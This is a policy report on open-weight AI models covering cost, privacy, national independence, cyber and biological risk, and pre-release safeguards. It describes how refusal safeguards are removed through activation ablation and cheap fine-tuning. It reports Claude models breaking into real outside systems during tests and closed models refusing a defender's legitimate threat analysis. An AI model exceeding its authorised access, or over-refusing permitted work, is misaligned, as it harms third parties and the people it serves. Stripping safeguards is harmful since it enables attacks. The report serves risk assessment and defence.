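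The best open model is usually somewhat worse than the best closed one, unlike a generic drug, which contains the same active ingredient as the original. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months on average. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months in July 2026. A delay of this size hardly matters to a firm that uses AI to sort invoices, so a closed supplier can't charge it much extra. But a firm that needs the most capable model usually has to buy a closed one, so open weights do little to limit what it pays.

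The pressure on prices also lasts only while somebody keeps releasing good models. Developers release weights when it suits their business, and they can stop. According to the argument daily.dev summarises, supply is already shrinking, as Alibaba offers more of its models only through its API, and Moonshot and Mistral attach conditions to their licences.

### Private use

People who run a model on their own machines don't have to send their questions to anyone. Users of a hosted service leave a record with the provider, and others may get hold of it. In January 2026, a US federal judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it for copyright infringement. According to Ferrari, Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, argues that a company using a closed model gives up business knowledge through its prompts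 and corrections, on top of the money it pays.

In 2025, Germany's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove the app of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, because it sent users' data to China. Italy's regulator also acted against the service. Neither regulator's concern applies to someone who runs DeepSeek's weights on a computer in Germany or Italy.

Users don't need the training data or training code to get this benefit, but they do need to run the model on a machine they control. Someone who rents an open model from a host has to trust the host instead of the developer, which may be no improvement. A local model also offers little protection if the computer is insecure or if the model searches the web on the user's behalf. The developer of a closed model can agree to install it on a customer's premises, which may keep the data there too. A bank might be able to negotiate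 such a deal, but an individual could not.

### Research that needs the weights

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by recording the values it computes while processing a request, altering some of them and observing how the answer changes. A hosted service normally returns only the finished answer, so this work requires the weights or special access from the developer.

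In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found in each a single pattern of internal activity that largely controlled whether the model refused a harmful request. When they suppressed the pattern, the model stopped refusing, and when they added it, the model refused harmless requests as well. The finding showed safety researchers how fragile these safeguards were, but it also gave everyone else a way to remove them with little computing power.

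Released weights let outsiders test a model without the developer's permission. Ferrari describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded DeepSeek's weights in 2025, examined them on its own servers, and documented censorship and security weaknesses. Released weights also make experiments easier to repeat, because a second laboratory can test the same downloaded file years later, even if the provider has updated or withdrawn the hosted model.

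Structured access can meet some of these needs, as OpenAI's arrangement with its GPT-2 partners showed, and closed developers also have their own interpretability researchers. But the developer decides who gets access and what they may publish. Researchers can avoid this problem by using open weights, though the models are somewhat weaker, and a finding about a small open model may not hold for a much more capable closed one.

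Weights alone are not enough for every kind of work:

| Purpose | With weights and the code to run them | What training data and training code add |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model cheaply or privately | Possible | Little |
| Adapting it to a language or trade | Usually possible | The chance to mix in original data, so that the model forgets less |
| Studying its internal workings | Possible | A way to trace behaviour back to what the model learned from |
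| Checking whether it saw test questions in training | Indirect clues only | A direct search |
| Repeating or varying the training | Impossible | The necessary materials, though not the computing power |
| Ruling out hidden behaviour | Impossible | Better evidence, but still no proof |

Hidden behaviour matters to businesses as well as researchers. A developer could train a model to insert a security flaw into the code it writes, but only in circumstances a tester might never try. Nathan Lambert, whom Willison quotes in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, says that people vastly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models come from China, even if the companies would run them entirely on their own premises. Willison blames the secrecy of the training data. Publishing the data would help, but the developer could still leave out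 the few documents that trained the hidden behaviour.

### National independence

Many governments want AI that a foreign company or state cannot take away. Most cannot afford to train a competitive model, so they often download a foreign one, adapt it to their own languages and laws, and run it in domestic data centres. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the US think tank Center for a New American Security, counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries that aim for greater self-reliance in AI. Most of these involve computing facilities. Among the projects that build models and disclose what they started from, most fine-tuned foreign open-weight models.

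In Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Pablo Chavez, who helped compile the CNAS data, reports that the index contained 50 language-model projects in January 2026. Of the 40 that disclosed their method, 17 trained a model from scratch, 19 adapted existing weights and four did both. The projects that adapted weights reported 36 uses of a base model, including 14 of Meta's Llama, seven of Mistral's models, six of Google's Gemma and five of Qwen.

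These figures are strong evidence that governments find open weights useful, but it is less clear whether using them makes a country independent. Chatham House, a British think tank, considers foreign open models significantly better than foreign proprietary ones for middle powers, but warns that they may still create dependence. A ministry that downloads a model still needs chips, hosting, engineers and eventually a newer model. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China is repeating the strategy of the telecoms company Huawei by giving away the weights and selling the technology around them.

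Dependence on foreign models can also be hard to see. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, the largest open-weight model from a Western laboratory at the time. Ferrari notes that the company used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for part of Inkling's training. A government that chose Inkling to avoid Chinese technology could still end up with a model that behaves like Kimi in some ways.

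CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* examines what would happen to national projects if suppliers stopped releasing model weights. Meta has already kept one important model, Muse Spark, closed. Before Meta added safeguards, the model's chemical and biological capabilities had crossed the company's "high risk" threshold, and Meta's AI chief said it was not suitable for open release in its current form. Meta still offers Muse Glimmer, a small open model that can run on a personal device, so governments may continue to receive small models while developers keep their best ones closed.

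China's position could also change. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for countries to encourage open source, and Alibaba returned to open releases of its largest models within days. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi demanded security and controllability in the same speech. Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance these demands with openness.

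If releases stopped, governments could still use and fine-tune the copies they already hold, but these models would fall further behind each year. Chavez suggests national projects could turn to the remaining suppliers, such as Google and Mistral, or train their own models. Projects that train from scratch can also help one another, since most national projects publish their weights.

More countries are choosing to train models from scratch. Such projects now make up about 40% of the model projects in the CNAS index. All the resulting models lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, but some are still useful. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned one of them, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, which it did better than one of Meta's Llama models.

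Training data and code matter most to a government worried about losing its suppliers. With the data, code and training recipe for Apertus, it could train a successor if it had the computers and staff, which it could not do with Llama's weights alone. Such a government would therefore do better to support a few complete releases, even of weaker models, than to collect the weights of stronger ones.

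### Concentrated power and political freedom

If people come to depend on AI for much of their work, the companies that control access to it will gain great influence over them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only open weights let users own an AI, rather than use it on a company's terms.

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, applies this argument to dictatorships in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026). He imagines a dissident who uses a chatbot to plan a protest. If she uses a closed service, the company has a record of her plans, which the government might demand or spies might steal. She may also be unable to pay for the service because she has no credit card from a bank the company accepts. She avoids both problems with a downloaded model.

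Gladstein's foundation has trained activists from countries including Afghanistan, Venezuela and Serbia to use AI assistants. He says he has seen activists use AI to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. These encouraging examples, from someone closely involved, show that AI is useful to activists. They are weaker evidence for local models, since Gladstein concedes that running AI on one's own device is at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the assistants activists need.

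Police and security ministries can download the same weights as dissidents. A ministry with a data centre can run K3 in full to search intercepted messages, while a dissident can run only what fits on her laptop. Open weights give her privacy she would not otherwise have, but they may help the ministry more. Whether she is better off overall depends on how much the ministry could already do with its own models.

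Similar doubts apply to the idea that openness reduces the power of companies. Voss cites a 2024 paper in *Nature* which found that talk of openness often helps to concentrate power in a few large firms, because hardly anyone else can train such models. Control over distribution can become concentrated too. Nvidia, which already sells most AI chips, has acquired Hugging Face, where many people get open models.

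Eiras and colleagues favour open release even for future systems with far greater abilities. They argue that it would help maintain a balance of power and let more people work on keeping such systems under control, though they call the debate highly speculative. Their argument is most convincing if many groups can afford to run the models. If only a few companies and states have enough computing power, publishing the weights will mainly redistribute power among them.

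## How much risk does releasing weights add?

Anyone, including criminals, can use open weights without permission. The companies behind the July 2026 open letter accept that this is dangerous but argue that it does not justify restrictions. Whether they are right depends on how much harm people will do with a released model that they could not have done without it. There was little evidence on this until 2026, when government testers and private researchers produced a good deal, nearly all of it about cyberattacks.

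### What the developer gives up

A developer that publishes weights can no longer monitor every user, ban users or recall the model. It also can no longer screen every request with a second program or repair a safeguard when someone finds a way around it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who hold the weights can often reverse this training easily.

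Some monitoring may still be possible after weights are released. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that companies which host open models for customers know which models they are running, so they could help a developer look for misuse. This would not cover copies on private machines.

### Marginal risk

Losing control of a harmless model hurts no one, so Kapoor and colleagues ask about marginal risk, the risk to society with the release minus the risk without it. A chatbot that recites a dangerous recipe adds little risk if the same recipe is easy to find on the web.

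They divide the assessment into six steps, based on a method from computer security, and try it on two kinds of misuse:

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who might do what, and with what resources? | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for a way into software | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of celebrities or people they know |
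| 2. How great is the risk without open models? | Attackers have used automated search tools for years | Photo editors and face-swapping tools came first; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| 3. What defences exist already? | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own search tools | Platforms can remove images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals |
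| 4. What shows that open models add risk? | No known case of malicious users succeeding with one | Vast numbers of images, and several documented cases of harm |
| 5. How easily can people defend against the added risk? | Fairly easily, since defenders can use the same models | With difficulty, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. What does the analysis assume? | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and use them | People will go on misusing old models even if new ones are safer |

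Kapoor and colleagues concluded in February 2024 that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. They also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those studies may have been right about the danger, but they didn't show that open models had increased it.

How much risk a release adds depends on what it is compared with. The baseline can be the world as it stands, or a world in which the developer offers the same model only as a hosted service. The second comparison requires checking the hosted service's safeguards, because if users can easily get round them, publishing the weights adds less risk than it seems to.

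Even a complete risk assessment isn't enough to decide whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### When each release raises the baseline

Judging each release by its marginal risk can miss the risk that builds up over a series of releases. Suppose ten developers in turn publish slightly better models, and each model raises the yearly chance of a major attack by half a percentage point. Every developer can truthfully say that its model is hardly more dangerous than what people could already download, but together they have raised the chance by five percentage points.

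Let R₀ be the risk before the first release and Rₙ the risk after the nth. The marginal risk of the nth release is Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁, and the marginal risks of all n releases add up to Rₙ − R₀. If a government allows any release that adds less than L, it allows a total increase of up to n × L, which grows without bound as releases continue.

A developer can reply that the comparison is still the right one for its own decision, because withholding a model protects nobody if thousands of people already have an equally capable one. That is true, but the first developer to publish a more capable model can't use this argument. It might say instead that a rival would soon have published one anyway. This is a forecast, and if every developer relies on it, they can make it come true.

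Defences also improve. Once defenders have fixed the flaws that last year's models could find, another model of the same ability does less damage than the first one did. An estimate of the total risk has to account for these improvements rather than just add up old figures.

The most practical answer is to report both the risk that a release adds beyond what is available today and the risk that all releases have added since a fixed date. A developer deciding whether to release one model needs the first figure, while a government setting policy for all models needs both.

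### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI's July study measured how far open models lagged in cyber capabilities. It tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the most capable open model when it was released.

The first part consisted of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. AISI rated 18 as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

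The second part used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses, to test whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself. In one range, "The Last Ones", the model starts with a foothold in a company's network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models even then.

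AISI concluded that the leading open models were four to seven months behind. It had found a gap of six to ten months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

The open models were cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. At the full-run prices, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though repeated runs help little if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

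AISI states several limits. Its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI used only a few ranges and considers them weaker evidence than the narrow tasks. When a model stalled, the testers could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan. They made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they probably underestimated them slightly. The open models' running costs may also differ, because AISI used other hosts. The results cover only cyber capabilities.

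The lag matters because defenders can use it to prepare. If a closed developer's new model is unusually good at hacking, the developer can offer it first to the people who maintain important software. They then have until an open model catches up to find and fix flaws. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. However, AISI's figure describes the past, so those defenders could not tell from it how long they had. AISI warned that the result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring.

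In July AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* puts it well behind the best closed models. On "The Last Ones", a multi-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The testers also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The most serious outcome is running code of the model's own choosing on the target. K3 never did this, while the leading closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

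These results were preliminary and came from a small set of tests. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Judging by the scores alone therefore overstates the advantage closed models give an attacker without special access, and understates K3's marginal risk.

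The security company Irregular also saw the gap closing on some long tasks. In its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 had its first successes on a test where every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models had first scored above zero only a few months before K3.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was a larger advance. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai had trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model also became much better at exploiting them. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench, which Z.ai had not intended. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the risk and gave selected security partners early access, but it had published the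 weights by early September.

On 29 September Anthropic released the study by Fasano and colleagues, which compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) explains that the researchers ran two sets of tests in isolated environments, against targets set up only for the tests. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other test, the models had to take full control of open-source programs in 100 tasks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero.

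In another trial, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and used them together to build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This result is more worrying than the scores, because the model had no list of known flaws to start from.

Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. The study concludes that the release significantly increased what malicious people can do, though defenders can benefit too.

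Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's. It also designed the tests and used its own model as the point of comparison. The comparison of safeguards deserves the most caution, since Anthropic was in effect testing its own product against a rival's. But other testers, including CAISI twelve days earlier, also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable for an open model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once in Irregular's tests. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading models.

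Epoch AI gives a slightly lower estimate of GLM-5.3's ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) combined several tests into one index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August would be before Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may match Mythos Preview at building certain attacks but not in overall ability.

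Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, published a rebuttal on 6 October. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) summarises his argument that the case for banning open models was weaker because, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. (Interconnects AI is among the signatories in Microsoft's copy of the open letter.) This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about the longer run, since criminals need time to adopt a new tool, and an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no record with an AI company.

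### Recorded misuse

The evidence on fake sexual images is older than these cyber tests, but it concerns real people, and several cases had caused clear harm by early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues explain that people can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and then share the tuned model, which anyone can use without skill. The developer of a closed image generator can block requests for such images.

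Image models that run on a phone caused this harm, so a policy that restricted only the most powerful models would not have prevented it. These models can no longer be withdrawn. Kapoor and colleagues recommend acting against versions made specifically for abuse and against the spread of the images, which requires cooperation from social networks and sites where people share customised models.

### Do open weights favour defenders?

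The signatories of the open letter expect openness to make AI safer overall. They argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that many independent teams will find an open model's weaknesses and build safeguards for it. They add that if society relies on a few closed models, the failure of any one of them could do great damage.

Hugging Face's experience illustrates the first argument. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports that when the company tried to analyse data about a threat, closed models refused because they misclassified the company as an attacker. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face ran on its own servers, answered its questions and recommended defences. If an attacker has an open model, safeguards on closed models that cannot distinguish defenders from attackers hinder only the defenders.

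Closed models have also caused serious incidents. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, even though Anthropic controlled access to the models throughout. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed the fourth, which dated from January and came to light in August. Anthropic could search for these cases because it held the transcripts. If someone had run an open model on a private machine, outsiders might have had nothing to search.

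These examples show that defenders gain from open weights, but the letter's argument holds only if they gain more than attackers do. Defenders know their own systems and can search a program for flaws before anyone else sees it, but attackers need only one flaw that the defenders have missed. Defenders get a head start when a developer gives them a model first, but not when the developer publishes the weights on the first day. However, early access usually goes to selected partners, so a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have to wait for an open model.

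In cybersecurity, defenders gain an advantage over time because they can repair the flaws they find. A software company can send one fix to millions of machines, and the attack then fails on every machine that installs it. But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. A report dated 29 October 2026 and listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 to develop. Defenders will keep their advantage only if they deliver updates faster, and many organisations are slow to install them.

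Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the letter's reasoning in a statement Anthropic published in July. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition for at least some uses. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, and gave biology as an example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as Operation Warp Speed, the US Covid-19 vaccine programme, had shown.

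Amodei nevertheless opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks. He was more worried that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, which it could do without publishing anything. He called for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

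Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, which Amodei denied. His published position doesn't support the charge, though a company that sells closed models would gain from tests that are harder for open models to pass. A more substantial objection concerns the biological example. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which using a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with using the internet. They added that information may not be the main obstacle. An attacker must also obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work, and governments can intervene at those stages.

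Those studies tested models far weaker than today's. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a newer evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biological and cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which involved knowledge useful for both research and weapons. That doesn't show that an amateur could complete the laboratory work using its answers.

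Amodei's distinction between the two fields is sound even if his forecast proves wrong. If an open model turns out to be better at hacking than its developer expected, people will suffer losses, but they can fix the software flaws it exploits. They can't patch the human immune system in the same way, and a vaccine takes months or years to develop, manufacture and distribute. A developer should therefore require stronger evidence of safety in biology than in cybersecurity before it publishes weights, and good results on cyber tests cannot provide that evidence.

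## What can a developer do before releasing weights?

A developer can't repair a model's safeguards after publishing its weights. Any protection has to be in place before release and withstand attempts to remove it by people who have their own copy of the model. This rules out most of the safeguards used on hosted models.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) reviews the measures still available to developers of open-weight models. Some change the model, some are tools that accompany it, and others are procedures such as audits. The institute's researchers offer no guarantees and describe their ratings of these measures as best guesses. They think the two most important are curating the training data, which lowers the risk of a release, and auditing with full access to the model, which measures the risk.

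Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe 16 unsolved problems in five groups. They also looked at what developers say they do. From each of ten organisations, they took the most downloaded language model family of 2025 and searched its documentation for safeguards that matter specifically for open weights:

| Group | Example of an unsolved problem | Families whose documents mention it |
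|---|---|---|
| Training data curation | Whether filtering works when harmful and useful skills overlap, as in hacking | 6 of 10 |
| Tamper-resistant training | How to stop a model from using harmful text that it looks up | 0 of 10 |
| Tampering tests | Which modifications a worst-case test should include | 1 of 10 |
| Staged release | Whether outsiders can reconstruct a part of the model that the developer holds back | 0 of 10 |
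| Tracing models after release | How to make a watermark that survives fine-tuning | 0 of 10 |

Even on data curation, Alibaba and Google each wrote no more than three sentences, though a developer may have done more than it wrote down.

### Filtering the training data

Before pre-training, a developer can remove text on a dangerous subject from the training data, so that an attacker has to teach the model the subject from the beginning. This is much harder than bringing back knowledge that a model has learned to withhold, which fine-tuning can easily do.

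O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their two-step filter first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of suspect terms, such as "pathogen". A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then classifies the flagged documents to determine which to remove. About 92% of the pre-training documents skipped the second step, so the filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

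The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In pre-training it discarded every document the list flagged, 8.4% of the total, including a good deal of harmless science. It used the second step only for one version of the model, in the last stage of training.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers measured their knowledge with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on this test, while random guessing would score 25%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. They also built a version in which the model is never shown the choices together, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance.

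The researchers then attacked their models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, over 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added afterwards. Filtering did not lower overall scores on tests of non-biological knowledge, common sense and reading.

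However, these models were weak. The team stopped training once the unfiltered version got half the public test right, and it never turned any of them into a chatbot. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a larger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. It may also use harmless text to work out some of what the filter removed. Casper and colleagues list both as open problems.

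Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous text that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant summary. An attacker could therefore connect a filtered model to a search engine. The researchers argue that such a model adds little, since anyone who can find the text can read it without help. This argument is weaker if a filtered model can still explain a difficult paper to a beginner. Nobody has tested on realistic tasks how much worse a filtered model with a search tool does than an unfiltered one.

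An attack of 10,000 steps is also not long in absolute terms. It took less than a day on two high-end processors, and running it longer would cost little more. The researchers expect the main obstacle to be finding good training text. Building the public test and its accompanying collection of papers cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble, though the researchers don't know how much harder.

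Filtering training data seems to work against dangers that depend on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. It has not worked reliably against toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which need no special knowledge. Hacking may be harder to filter than virology, because programmers need much of the same knowledge to fix security flaws as attackers need to exploit them.

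How thoroughly a developer filters also matters. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data of its open-weight model gpt-oss and cut several other biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two did about equally well on biology. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn from the half of a dataset that remains. But it does mean that a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data is weak evidence that the model lacks hazardous knowledge unless the model is also tested.

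### Training the model to resist tampering

Filtering has to happen before pre-training, the most expensive step, so a developer with a finished model would rather remove the dangerous knowledge from it. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, usually called unlearning. One method, circuit breaking, uses further training to scramble the model's internal activity on harmful text but preserve it on harmless text. Other methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights to reduce its effect.

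These methods can work well against people who only type requests. In the *Deep Ignorance* tests, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering until the researchers changed the model's weights. It then failed quickly, even when they fine-tuned the model on encyclopedia articles with no biology in them. A company that fine-tunes such a model on its own documents could remove the safeguard by accident.

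The usual explanation is that this kind of training changes how the model uses its knowledge without removing that knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites seven studies in which unlearning failed after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues write that inventors of defences often report that they withstand thousands of examples, but that the best hold for several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

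Part of the disagreement comes from the lack of a common test. One team may try a single kind of fine-tuning at one setting, while another searches for the setting that does the most damage. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a shared set of nine kinds of tampering and applied them to 21 open-weight models, tuning each attack to each model. We can be more confident in a defence that withstands these tuned attacks than in one that only its developers have tested.

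Resistance training is still useful on top of filtering. Circuit breaking made the filtered models refuse to use dangerous text in the prompt, which filtering alone could not do. But no combination of defenses in the *Deep Ignorance* study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

A filtered model lacks the removed knowledge even when a vaccine laboratory uses it. A developer that wants one version with that knowledge for trusted customers and another without it for the public would have to pay for two training runs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from the research company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, proposes a way to get both versions from one run. The method is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

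GRAM adds a small module for each dangerous subject to every layer of the network. With four subjects, the relevant part of a layer computes

output = C(x) + m₁M₁(x) + m₂M₂(x) + m₃M₃(x) + m₄M₄(x)

where x is the input, C is the large general-purpose part, and M₁ to M₄ are the modules. Each m is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off or deleted. During training, every document carries a label. When the model reads about virology, it uses both C and the virology module to predict the next word, but the training updates the module every time and the rest of the network only some of the time. Virology therefore collects in its module. Before publishing the weights, the developer deletes that module.

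The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The researchers expressed each result as a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training run needed to reach the same score. A ratio of 0.5 means the model scored as well as an ordinary model halfway through training. Deleting a module lowered the ratio for its subject about as much as filtering would have, with little effect on performance on general text.

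GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. With half the documents unlabelled, filtering left a ratio of 0.85 on the subjects it should have removed, and GRAM left 0.60. Filtering leaves an unlabelled virology paper in the training data, so the whole network learns from it. In GRAM, the virology module seems to absorb most of the paper's content because that module already specialises in the subject. This could be a real advantage, since nobody can label trillions of tokens accurately.

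The evidence on tampering is thinner than the evidence on filtering. Roland and colleagues attacked their models with about half a million tokens of text on the deleted subject, roughly one six-hundredth of what the *Deep Ignorance* models faced. They call this a limited adversary and expect a better-equipped one to recover some of the knowledge. They also trained models of up to five billion parameters and found that the gap between the ordinary model and the reduced one widened with size. But they note that this gap is relative, and that in absolute terms larger models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to have lost.

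The results all measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can help someone complete a task. The researchers don't know whether the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant would spread the knowledge out again. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and may never do so. In his July statement on open weights, which Anthropic published, Amodei nevertheless called this line of research a promising way to make open models safer.

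A developer that plans only one open release gains little from GRAM if it can label its data well, because filtering gives the same result more simply. GRAM makes more sense for a company that wants to sell the complete model as a hosted service and publish a reduced one. A simpler alternative for such a company is to train and publish a filtered model, then teach the dangerous subjects to a small add-on that it keeps private. This worked about as well as GRAM in the main experiment, but did worse when labels were missing or several add-ons were used at once.

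### Testing the model as an attacker would use it

A developer needs to test whether the safeguards it added in training work. Developers usually test safety by sending harmful requests to the finished model and counting refusals. This doesn't measure the risk of releasing open weights, because an attacker will alter the model first. In a worst-case test, the developer acts as the attacker by removing the refusals and training the model to be as dangerous as possible, then measures how dangerous it has become.

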